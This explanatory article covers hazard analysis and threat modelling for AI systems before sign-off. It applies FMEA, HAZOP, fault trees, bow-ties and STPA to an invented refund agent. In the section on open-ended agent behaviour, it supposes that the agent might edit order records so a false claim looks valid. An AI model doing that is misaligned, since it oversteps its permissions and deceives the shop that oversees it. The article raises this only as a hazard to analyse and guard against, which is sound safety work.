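# Threat modelling and cause-and-effect analysis of AI systems before release

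## What is analysed before an AI system is signed off, and why

Threat modelling and hazard analysis are ways of working out, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm and what might prevent that. Most of the methods come from aviation, nuclear power, process engineering and computer security. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some military projects brought new dangers. Engineers then worried mainly about physical failures, such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating. They began to consider software later, and AI later still. An AI developer, or a company that builds on another developer's model, can now do the same kind of analysis before sign-off, which is the decision by a named person or body to release a system or to start using it internally.

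MIT professor Nancy Leveson describes hazard analysis in *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". Because there is no wreckage to examine, the analyst has to describe the system, identify what could go wrong and who could cause it, and then trace how causes would lead to effects.

### Describing the system and what it could cost

In an invented example, an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act. The agent reads customers' messages and the shop's order records. It pays refunds of up to €200 itself. For larger refunds, it sends a recommendation to a person, who decides. Separate software enforces the €200 limit. The shop logs what the agent does, and an employee reviews the logs once a day.

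The system is the AI model together with the software, people, procedures and organisation around it. Analysts choose where to draw its boundary, and Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise them to draw it around whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material gets out, but they cannot control the wind or, perhaps, the nearby city. By that rule, the shop's system includes the approver and the log reviewer but not the customers.

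With AI, the boundary of the system being analysed is often harder to draw, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found no standard way to list who depends on whom in such a chain (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). If a shop rents the model behind its product, the model's developer probably doesn't know who approves that product.

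A loss is an outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable. To find losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest asking who has a stake in the system and what they value, and turning each answer into something they could lose. The circle can be wide. For self-driving cars, Ziosi and colleagues point to a standard from the engineering body IEEE that counts taxi unions and parking enforcers among the people to consider. For the refund agent, three losses will do:

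- L-1: The shop pays out money that it does not owe.
- L-2: A customer does not get a refund that the shop owes.
- L-3: A customer's personal data reaches someone who has no right to it.

None of these entries includes a cause. "The approver makes a mistake" would be a poor entry because it focuses attention on one person before anyone has looked at other possible causes.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A chemical plant that is leaking toxic gas is in such a state even when the wind carries the gas away from people. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. Leveson and Thomas do not count flight as a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are built to fly. They would count two aircraft being too close together.

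Hazards can last a long time, which gives people a chance to step in. Google's reliability engineers give an example in an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Google runs a program that cuts the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified. When it took effect, a significant outage followed.

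Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Some risk usually remains after safeguards are in place, and whoever signs off the system accepts this residual risk. In some industries, they base that decision on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Hazard analysis and threat modelling

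Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes, whether or not anyone intends harm. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and what would have to be true for the harm to occur. In computer security, the threat is normally an adversary, so a threat model of that kind would include a customer who lies about a missing parcel but not an order record with the wrong delivery date, even though the wrong date may cost the shop just as much.

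Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings, in particular by keeping its information confidential, intact and available. Khlaaf objects that AI researchers have borrowed security tools, such as bug bounties and scores for ranking vulnerabilities, to look for harms those tools were not meant to find. On this view, a threat is one kind of hazard, and threat modelling belongs inside a wider hazard analysis. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, go further and define safety to cover both intentional and accidental losses.

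AI developers use "threat model" for analyses of both attacks and accidents. Ziosi and colleagues describe a form of "threat modelling" that traces routes to harm from a system's capabilities and setting and does not require an attacker. The loose usage is understandable, because misuse of AI does not fit the security picture very well. Somebody who gets a chatbot to write a scam letter has not broken into anything, and the chatbot is working normally. There is an adversary, as in security, but the harm falls on someone outside the system, as in safety. A developer's "threat model" may or may not cover accidents, so a reader has to check.

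### Why testing the model is not enough

Developers rely heavily on tests of the model itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe how companies run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. They point out that these tests alone cannot measure risk. Testers may also give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results.

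Better tests would help with some of this, but a more basic difficulty would remain: somebody has to think of a question before anyone can test for the answer. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs registered the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. No part had broken, and a tester who checked the software against its requirements would have had no reason to fail it.

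Google's engineers describe the same gap in their own practice. They worked for about fifteen years to make systems behave as designed, and now they also want to know whether the design is right.

Assessors also need to analyse the setting, because they can't tell which safeguards a system needs by examining the system alone. McDermid and colleagues give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it moves among frail people who may do something unexpected, so the designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Khlaaf makes a similar point about general-purpose models. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. If a model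 has no stated operating conditions, its assessors face more uses, and so more risks, than they can work through.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the strongest form of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They note that a phishing email may be an ordinary message that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend putting most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

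They acknowledge several limits to their argument. It is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train the model to refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. That seems the better position, especially for agents. An agent that also builds the web page and sends the messages has much more information about the scheme than a model that only drafts the email.

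Testing is still necessary. An analyst who suspects that a model could help with some step of an attack needs a test to find out whether it can. The analysis also suggests what to test, and Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the things it produces. But model tests can't answer questions about other parts of the system. Measuring how often the shop's agent misreads an order record, for example, won't show whether reviewing the logs once a day is often enough.

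### Why the timing matters

The usual argument for starting the analysis early is that mistakes cost more to fix later. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated the cost of fixing a requirements mistake in a system such as a large spacecraft or military aircraft. A fix that costs 1 unit while engineers are still writing the requirements costs 3 to 8 during design, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is operating. Leveson and Thomas also cite Frola and Miller's 1984 claim that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions at the concept stage.

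The evidence that software issues take more effort to fix later is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in effort. They also traced nearly every citation for the rule to one book and its related works, which drew on data from the 1970s. Their own sample is limited because all 171 teams followed the same development process, one promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Neither their data nor the 1970s data comes from AI systems.

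The cost argument probably depends on what has to change. Lowering the refund limit from €200 to €100 should be a small job at any stage, but reorganising the shop so that a person sees every refund is much easier before the shop has built its processes around the agent.

Irreversible losses are a stronger reason to start early. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of repairing an issue, but not the damage it does before it is repaired. Google's engineers say that the error budget, the amount of failure a team agrees to tolerate, has to be zero for privacy breaches and data loss. No later fix makes leaked data private again. Nor can a later fix undo the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model. McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework includes controls against this theft, because a thief could replicate the model.

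A model's weights can be stolen before it is launched publicly. A developer may also use a new model for its own coding or research well before any customer sees it, and some dangers are present from that day. The Google DeepMind framework lists models that could greatly accelerate AI development, a danger that would plausibly appear first inside the company that trained them. Some harms only show up in use, so there is a case for learning from deployment, but a company that begins its analysis when it sets a launch date has already skipped the sign-off for internal use.

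### The three parts of a hazard analysis

Google's engineers divide any hazard analysis into a model of the system, a theory of causation and a search procedure. "Model" here means a description, usually a diagram, not an AI model.

An analyst is likely to miss whatever the diagram leaves out. Google's engineers had mostly drawn diagrams of how data moves between services. Some of these diagrams had more than a hundred boxes, and they did not show what each part was responsible for or which parts could cause a critical outage.

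The theory of causation is easier to overlook, because people hold one without noticing. Leveson starts from John Stuart Mill, who defined a cause as the whole set of conditions that together are enough to produce an effect. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, so no single one of them is the cause. Many engineers use a simpler model, a chain in which each event causes the next. For example, the brakes fail, so the car does not stop in time and hits the car in front. An analyst who thinks this way will look for parts that can break and try to make them more reliable or put barriers between them. That works well when accidents come from broken parts, but it helps little with the Mars lander.

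Chains of direct causes also leave out indirect ones. Most people accept that drunk driving causes accidents, although many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober ones crash. In a nuclear plant, safety depends largely on a protection system that is supposed to be independent of everything else. An analyst who follows only direct links may assume it really is independent and miss a common cause, a single fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once.

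The search procedure determines where the analyst looks and in what order. Google's engineers had mostly worked upwards from past outages to general patterns. This is sensible when there are plenty of outages to study, but it gives little warning of failures that have never happened, and the better the engineers became at preventing outages, the fewer they had to study. Other procedures do not depend on past failures. An analyst can take one part at a time and ask what follows if it goes wrong, or start with a hazard and work backwards to its possible causes. Either way, the search covers only what is in the diagram. If the shop's diagram shows the agent, the payment software and the approver but not the employee who reads the logs, the analysis will not cover what happens when that employee is off sick.

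## Methods that trace component failures to harm

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) calls a search inductive if it runs from cause to effect and deductive if it runs from effect to cause. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and event trees are inductive, while fault trees are deductive. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts in the middle of the causal chain and looks for both causes and effects.

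FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP are several decades old. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety programme, Teikari (2014) points out that when these methods were developed, most systems consisted of mechanical and electrical parts. Engineers know a good deal about how such parts fail.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed the method in the 1940s and described the procedure in a 1949 document. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that some writers instead credit Ford with inventing it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then.

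The analyst divides the system into components and writes down what each one is for. A failure mode is a way a component can fail to do its job, and most components have several. For each failure mode, the analyst records the possible causes and traces the effect upwards through the system. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*).

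Vesely and colleagues show why it matters to list failure modes separately, using a system with two amplifiers, either of which can keep it running. Each amplifier fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If all failures were treated alike and the amplifiers failed independently, the chance of losing both would be 1 in a million. But 5 per cent of the failures are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier brings down the whole system. Another 5 per cent are assorted faults that the analysts, to be cautious, count as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the system by itself, and the two together have a chance of about 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first estimate.

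Here is a short FMEA of the refund agent. The analyst rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect in time (D), where 10 is the worst. The ratings are invented.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S×O×D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Quotes another customer's order in a reply | Personal data reaches a stranger | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
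| Agent | Turns down a small refund that the shop owes | The customer has to complain to get it | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Order records | Show a delivered parcel as lost | A false claim looks valid to everyone who checks | 5 | 3 | 8 | 120 |
| Payment software | Stops enforcing the €200 limit | The agent can pay out any sum | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Approver | Accepts a wrong recommendation without checking | The shop pays money that it does not owe | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
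| Log reviewer | Is off sick, with nobody to take over | Wrong payments continue for longer | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

The last column is the risk priority number, which engineers use to decide what to work on first. Its flaw is that a severe failure and a minor one can score the same. The payment software scores 10×2×3 = 60 and could empty the shop's account, while the refused small refund scores 3×4×5 = 60 and is a nuisance. A team that acts only on scores above 100 would address neither. The engineering body SAE revised its FMEA standard for the car industry to give less weight to such cut-offs. Multiplying the ratings is also questionable because they are ranks, and a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. An easy precaution is to review every failure mode with a high severity, whatever its risk priority number.

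FMEA also deals with one failure at a time. In the approver's row, the analyst assumes the agent has already made a mistake, and the table has no good place to record the two failures together. Vesely and colleagues describe a version that covers pairs of failures, but they consider it practical only for fairly simple systems. They also warn against letting the work become form-filling and against leaving a complex system to a single analyst.

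### HAZOP

Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP, in which a team looks for ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. Sulaman and colleagues say the team usually has five or six analysts and a leader. Teikari expects the work to take several weeks.

The team divides the system into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe, and identifies the quantities that matter in each, such as flow, pressure or temperature. It pairs each quantity with a list of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. "More" with "flow" means too much liquid is flowing through the pipe, and "reverse" means the liquid is flowing backwards. For each realistic deviation, the team traces the causes and consequences, then decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

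The guide words work quite well on the refund agent. Applied to a payment, "no" means the customer never receives the money, and "more" means they receive €180 instead of €18. "As well as" means they get both a refund and a replacement for the same parcel. "Other than" means the money goes to the wrong person. "Reverse" means the shop charges the customer instead of refunding them, a case people might easily miss without the prompt.

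Software teams have adapted the list. Teikari describes a Korean project to build a digital protection system for nuclear reactors, where the team used longer phrases, such as a sensor value below its minimum range. One module was meant to shut down the reactor when coolant flow was low. The team found that it handled an impossible sensor reading correctly, but only after running all its other logic. They judged that this did not affect safety but suggested moving the check to the front. The engineers used HAZOP to find the parts of the design most likely to contain defects, then drew fault trees to locate the errors.

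### Fault trees

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces fault tree analysis to American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. The analyst chooses one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, down to basic events that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must happen together.

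The analyst has to choose how finely to break down the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that people more often use too much detail than too little. For example, a valve has over a hundred parts, and hardly anyone has failure data for most of them.

In this example, the top event is "the shop pays a wrongful refund above €200". The probabilities below are invented and apply to each request for a refund above €200 that the shop does not owe.

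- **Top event: the shop pays a wrongful refund above €200** (OR: either route is enough)
  - **Route A** (AND: both must happen)
    - The agent wrongly recommends the refund: 0.02
    - The approver accepts the recommendation: 0.10
  - **Route B** (AND: both must happen)
    - The agent wrongly tries to pay the refund directly: 0.02
    - The limit check fails: 0.001

Route A has a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, and Route B has a probability of 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. Their sum is 0.00202, or about 1 wrongful payment in 500 such requests. This sum is exact if the two routes cannot both happen to the same request. Otherwise, it counts the overlap twice, which makes almost no difference with probabilities this small.

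A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed to do so. This tree has two minimal cut sets. In one, the agent makes a wrong recommendation and the approver accepts it. In the other, the agent attempts a payment and the limit check fails. An analyst looks first for minimal cut sets with only one event, because these show that a single failure can cause the loss, but this tree has none.

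The tree also shows where more work would help. A perfect limit check would lower the total by only about 1 per cent, from 0.00202 to 0.002. If the approver accepted half as many wrong recommendations, the total would fall by almost half.

The shop can rule out the top event only by preventing at least one event in every minimal cut set. An approver who never accepted a wrong recommendation and a limit check that never failed would together rule it out, however badly the agent behaved. This is useful when the agent is the part the shop understands least.

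### When failures are not independent

The calculation for Route A depends on where the 0.10 came from. Suppose the shop gave the approver a set of wrongful claims with the full order records, and she accepted one in ten. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.10 then assumes independence, meaning that she is equally likely to accept a wrongful claim whether or not the agent has recommended it.

Now suppose she is busy and reads only the agent's summary of the case. If the agent has misread the order, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. Her acceptance rate rises to 0.50, also an invented number. Route A becomes 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 and the total 0.01002, about five times what it was. The agent has not changed, so a test of the agent alone would still give an error rate of 0.02.

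Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to write such a dependency into the event's description. The box should read "the approver accepts, given that the agent has wrongly recommended the refund". The shop then has to measure how often the approver accepts these wrong recommendations, using the material the approver actually sees.

An estimate of the chance of failure can be far too low if it ignores causes that components share. Stamatelatos and colleagues take three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, in a system that fails only if all three do. If they fail independently, the chance that the system fails is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a billion. But if 1 per cent of component failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, the chance of losing all three that way is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

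Identical parts are especially likely to fail together. McDermid and colleagues use the term common mode failure for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. They ask whether the idea could help to judge the strength of AI guardrails, and it seems likely to. Suppose the shop adds a second AI model to check the agent's recommendations, and this model misses 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, 0.1 per cent of wrongful requests (0.02 × 0.05) get past both. If the two models come from the same developer and share a blind spot that accounts for 30 per cent of the agent's errors, at least 0.6 per cent (0.02 × 0.30) get past. These figures are invented too, but a shop could estimate the real ones by giving both models the same difficult cases.

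Very small probabilities are suspect for a related reason. Vesely and colleagues write that careless analysts produce "absurd numbers" such as 10<sup>-16</sup>, which mean only that the system will fail in a way nobody considered. In one of their examples, the probability that hardware faults make a system unavailable in a given month is 1 in a million. Maintenance staff also switch the system off for five minutes every month to check it, which makes it unavailable about 0.01% of the time.

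### Event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree stops at the top event. To trace what could happen after it, an analyst can draw an event tree, which starts from one event and branches at each later safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works.

If the log reviewer notices 60 per cent of wrongful refunds, and the shop recovers the money in half of those cases, the tree has three outcomes: the shop gets the money back (0.30), the shop notices but cannot get it back (0.30), or nobody notices (0.40). The shop loses the money in the last two, so the chance that a wrongful request causes a lasting loss is 0.01002 × 0.70, or about 7 in 1,000. An unnoticed refund is worse than one the shop notices but cannot recover, because the same thing can keep happening.

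Each probability in an event tree depends on the events before it. If the reviewer also reads the agent's summaries instead of the orders, the 60 per cent estimate is too optimistic, for the same reason that the approver's 0.10 was.

In a bow-tie diagram, the fault tree goes on the left, the top event in the middle and the event tree on the right. Safeguards on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage. OpenAI describes layers of controls, in training and in guardrails around the model, which McDermid and colleagues compare to a bow-tie. The diagram can make it easy to see when one side has few safeguards. For a leak of personal data, the shop has few ways to limit the damage, so it has to rely on prevention.

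Real analyses of this kind can be very large. One for the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences, which draw on hundreds of fault trees, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues.

### When every part works as designed

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed them for hardware that breaks at random and at known rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and can be removed only by changing it. Khlaaf adds that analysts who concentrate on broken parts will miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar gap in traditional safety engineering, which largely assumed that a system working as intended was safe, an assumption that carmakers now have a standard for checking.

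The refund agent can lose money even when every part of the system works as intended. Suppose a customer falsely reports, in five separate messages, that five €150 items are missing from one order. The shop's policy is to refund claims below €200 without proof. The agent follows the policy, and the payment software correctly finds each refund below the limit, so none goes to the approver. The shop pays €750 that it does not owe. The FMEA table has no row for this case. The fault tree does not cover it either, because its top event is a single refund above €200.

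The objection is stronger against FMEA than against fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, using the example of a drawbridge that rises because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge has not failed, but its opening is a fault and belongs in the tree. An analyst could add "the limit applies to each refund and not to each order" in the same way. But the analyst has to think of it first, and a method built around failures gives little help with that. Leveson's STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control and feedback, is meant to prompt analysts directly for such cases. Sulaman and colleagues compared methods by applying them to the same system, a car's collision-avoidance system.

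The older methods have practical advantages. Teikari calls FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP standard practice in many fields, so engineers and regulators already know how to read the results. An outsider can audit a fault tree by checking that each minimal cut set leads to the top event and that recorded failures appear in the tree. The probabilities also let a manager compare two safeguards before paying for either. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that fault trees have helped some organisations cut the resources they use by as much as 40 per cent without changing the chance of the top event, though they advocate the method.

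Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of taking astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### What AI strains

FMEA begins with what a component is for and how it can fail. This is already difficult for ordinary software because, as Teikari notes, analysts often cannot see inside a block of code, do not know its failure modes and have to work at the level of whole functions. It is harder for a language model. The shop can specify that its agent should recommend only refunds that the shop owes, but nobody has a specification of the underlying model from which to list the ways it might fail. HAZOP probably suits language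 models best, since a team can apply guide words to intended behaviour without knowing how the model works.

An agent's behaviour is also open-ended. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to leave errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, out of fault trees because the possible actions are almost unlimited. They generally leave out conditions outside the design as well. These omissions may be reasonable for a trained crew following procedures, but unforeseen actions are a large part of the concern with an AI agent connected to other software. If the refund agent has permission to edit order records, it might change one so that a claim looks valid. A fault tree that leaves out such actions will give too low a total.

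Failure rates are a further difficulty because an AI model's rate depends on its inputs and, unlike a valve's, can rise when people learn what makes the model fail. The agent's error rate of 0.02 is an average over requests. It could be 0.01 on 95 per cent of requests and 0.21 on the other 5 per cent, which contain a misleading kind of receipt. If every dishonest customer learns of this and starts to send that kind of receipt, the rate for wrongful requests rises to 0.21, and the total for the fault tree rises about tenfold.

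An analyst can deal with some of this by estimating separate rates for different kinds of request and assuming the worst rate wherever customers have a reason to seek it out. The numbers for the limit check and the approver are easier to defend, which is another reason to make the design depend on the check and the approver rather than on the agent.

Even the approver's acceptance rate may change over time. As she sees hundreds of good recommendations in the shop, she comes to trust the agent and checks less carefully. Her acceptance rate can then drift from 0.10 towards 0.50 even though no component has failed. Fault trees have no loops, and Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut any feedback of this kind between two parts before drawing the tree.

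## Methods that treat safety as a problem of control and feedback

Fault trees leave out feedback loops, such as the approver's growing trust in the agent. Control engineers, who design things like thermostats and autopilots, routinely work with such loops. Nancy Leveson used their ideas in an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and later described in a book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

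In STAMP, accidents happen because a system does not adequately enforce its safety constraints, the conditions that keep it out of a hazardous state. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and toxic gas must stay inside the plant. A broken part can violate a constraint, but so can parts that work as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device worked as designed and disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

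Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include spare parts and interlocks as well as maintenance routines, laws, insurance and workplace culture. Component failures still matter in STAMP, as one of several ways to lose control.

Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events partly because analysts choose the links between the events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to fly an approach named after a radio beacon, Rozo, and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The chart used R for Rozo, but the computer used it for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Those events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry, each of which would be enough by itself. For instance, the captain skipped a check with the other pilot, the airline had not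 warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, or no international standard covered flight computer databases. An investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot, but one who wants to prevent another crash needs all seven explanations.

### What a controller needs

A controller is a person, organisation or machine that directs part of a system. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, say that successful control depends on having a goal (a preference function), a means of acting (controllability), a model of the process being controlled (a system model) and a way to observe that process (observability).

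The approver's goal is to pay the refunds that the shop owes and no others. She acts by approving or refusing. Her model is her understanding of what happened to the customer's order, and she observes the case through whatever appears on her screen.

Control can fail when only one of the four is missing or wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers off, as it should when an aircraft is in the air. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment. The pilots had a goal and a means of acting, but their model of the aircraft was wrong.

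Missing observation can be harder to spot. At the University of Graz, the brake pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots kept pressing. Adding the dip to the software was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

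*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) points out that in ordinary software the model of the process is usually just a few variables. An engineer can read them. The refund agent's language model has no variable for "the parcel arrived", so nobody can read its representation of a case in the same way. An analyst can still list the information that the agent receives, so observation is the more practical place to start.

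### STPA: losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists unsafe control actions and then identifies loss scenarios. SAE published a standard for STPA in March 2025.

Three hazards could lead to the shop's losses, which are wrongful payments (L-1), unpaid refunds (L-2) and leaked personal data (L-3):

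- H-1: The system has cleared a refund that the shop does not owe. [L-1]
- H-2: The system has refused a refund that the shop owes, or has not decided by the deadline. [L-2]
- H-3: The system has put one customer's personal data in a message to someone else. [L-3]

H-1 is not yet a loss, because someone may still stop the payment. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards, and to define them without naming components or using the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular.

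The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes "The system must not clear a refund that the shop does not owe." Another constraint covers violations of the first: "If the system clears such a refund, someone must find out in time to stop or recover the payment." Readers can use the labels in brackets to trace any later finding back to a loss.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what directs each part of the system, the actions they use to direct it, and the feedback they act on. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The refund system's control structure is small enough to fit in a table.

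| Controller | What it directs | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Agent and staff | Set the refund policy, the €200 limit and the staffing | None described |
| Approver | Payment software | Approves or refuses refunds above €200 | The agent's recommendation |
| Agent | Payment software | Pays or refuses refunds up to €200 | Customers' messages and order records |
| Payment software | The shop's account | Transfers money or blocks a payment | The amount and who requested it |
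| Log reviewer | Nothing described | None described | The agent's logs, once a day |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can make some flaws "painfully obvious", and two are visible here. The log reviewer gets feedback but has no stated way to act on it. If the logs show a string of wrongful refunds, it is unclear whether the reviewer can suspend the agent or only write to a manager. The managers can change the limit but get no feedback on whether the current one is working.

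An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent, and the recipient may ignore it. Formal authority can also differ from actual influence. For example, the approver has authority over large refunds, but if she accepts nearly everything the agent recommends, the agent is effectively making the decisions.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks when each action in the control structure would create a hazard. An action can be missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The table below applies these four types to one action, "approve a refund above €200".

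| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | UCA-1: The approver does not approve a refund above €200 when the shop owes it. [H-2] |
| Wrong | UCA-2: The approver approves a refund above €200 when the shop does not owe it. [H-1] |
| Wrong | UCA-3: The approver approves €900 when the shop owes €300. [H-1] |
| Mistimed | UCA-4: The approver approves a refund for a returned item before the warehouse has checked the parcel. [H-1] |
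| Mistimed | UCA-5: The approver approves a refund that the shop owes after the deadline has passed. [H-2] |
| Wrong duration | UCA-6: The approver leaves a standing approval in force after the reason for it has gone. [H-1] |

The last row would normally be empty because a single approval takes only a moment. It applies only if the shop allows standing approvals, such as one covering everyone who bought a faulty kettle.

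Each entry names the controller, the action and the circumstances that make the action unsafe. The circumstances have to be actual conditions, not somebody's beliefs. "The approver approves a refund because she thinks the parcel was lost" would be a poor entry, because it includes one explanation for the action and may stop the analyst from looking for others.

The analyst keeps UCA-2 on the list even though the log reviewer might notice the mistake. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, and a safeguard may fail when it is needed. The shop would also want to prevent wrongful approvals whether or not the reviewer catches them.

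The same questions help with the customer who claims five €150 items in five separate messages. Here the analyst asks when it would be wrong for the agent to "pay a refund of up to €200". Leveson and Thomas include previous actions among the circumstances to consider, so the analyst should ask about refunds the agent has already paid on the same order. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the whole order.

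Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that there is no other way for a control action to be unsafe. The proof does not cover the circumstances in which an action is unsafe, and there is no fixed list of these. An analyst who does not know that customers can send several claims about one order may therefore fill in every column and still miss the problem.

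### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen, and how a correct action could have no effect. The analyst looks for causes in the controller, its feedback, the path of the command and the controlled process. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) teaches this step as a set of sentences to complete.

In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) put the same prompts as plain questions to the people who know the system. Their example is an engineer at Google who does not withdraw a faulty software release. One question is why the engineer might do nothing even though the error reports are correct. Perhaps two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond. Another is why the old version might not come back even if the engineer gives the command. Perhaps it depends on another service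 that someone has since switched off.

For the refund agent, suppose that a customer claims €400 for a parcel that in fact arrived. The shop could lose the money in any of these ways:

- Controller: The approver's screen shows that the parcel arrived, but she approves the refund anyway because she has 80 cases to finish and assumes that the agent has checked.
- Feedback: Nothing on her screen shows that the parcel arrived, so she approves a claim that looks valid.
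- Path of the command: She refuses the refund, but a colleague who has the same case open approves it a moment later, and the payment software acts on the last command it receives.
- Controlled process: The payment software receives her refusal and pays nothing, but the customer gets the card company to reverse the original charge.

The card company is missing from the control structure, so the analyst should go back and add it. Leveson and Thomas expect this kind of revision and do not treat the four steps as a strict sequence.

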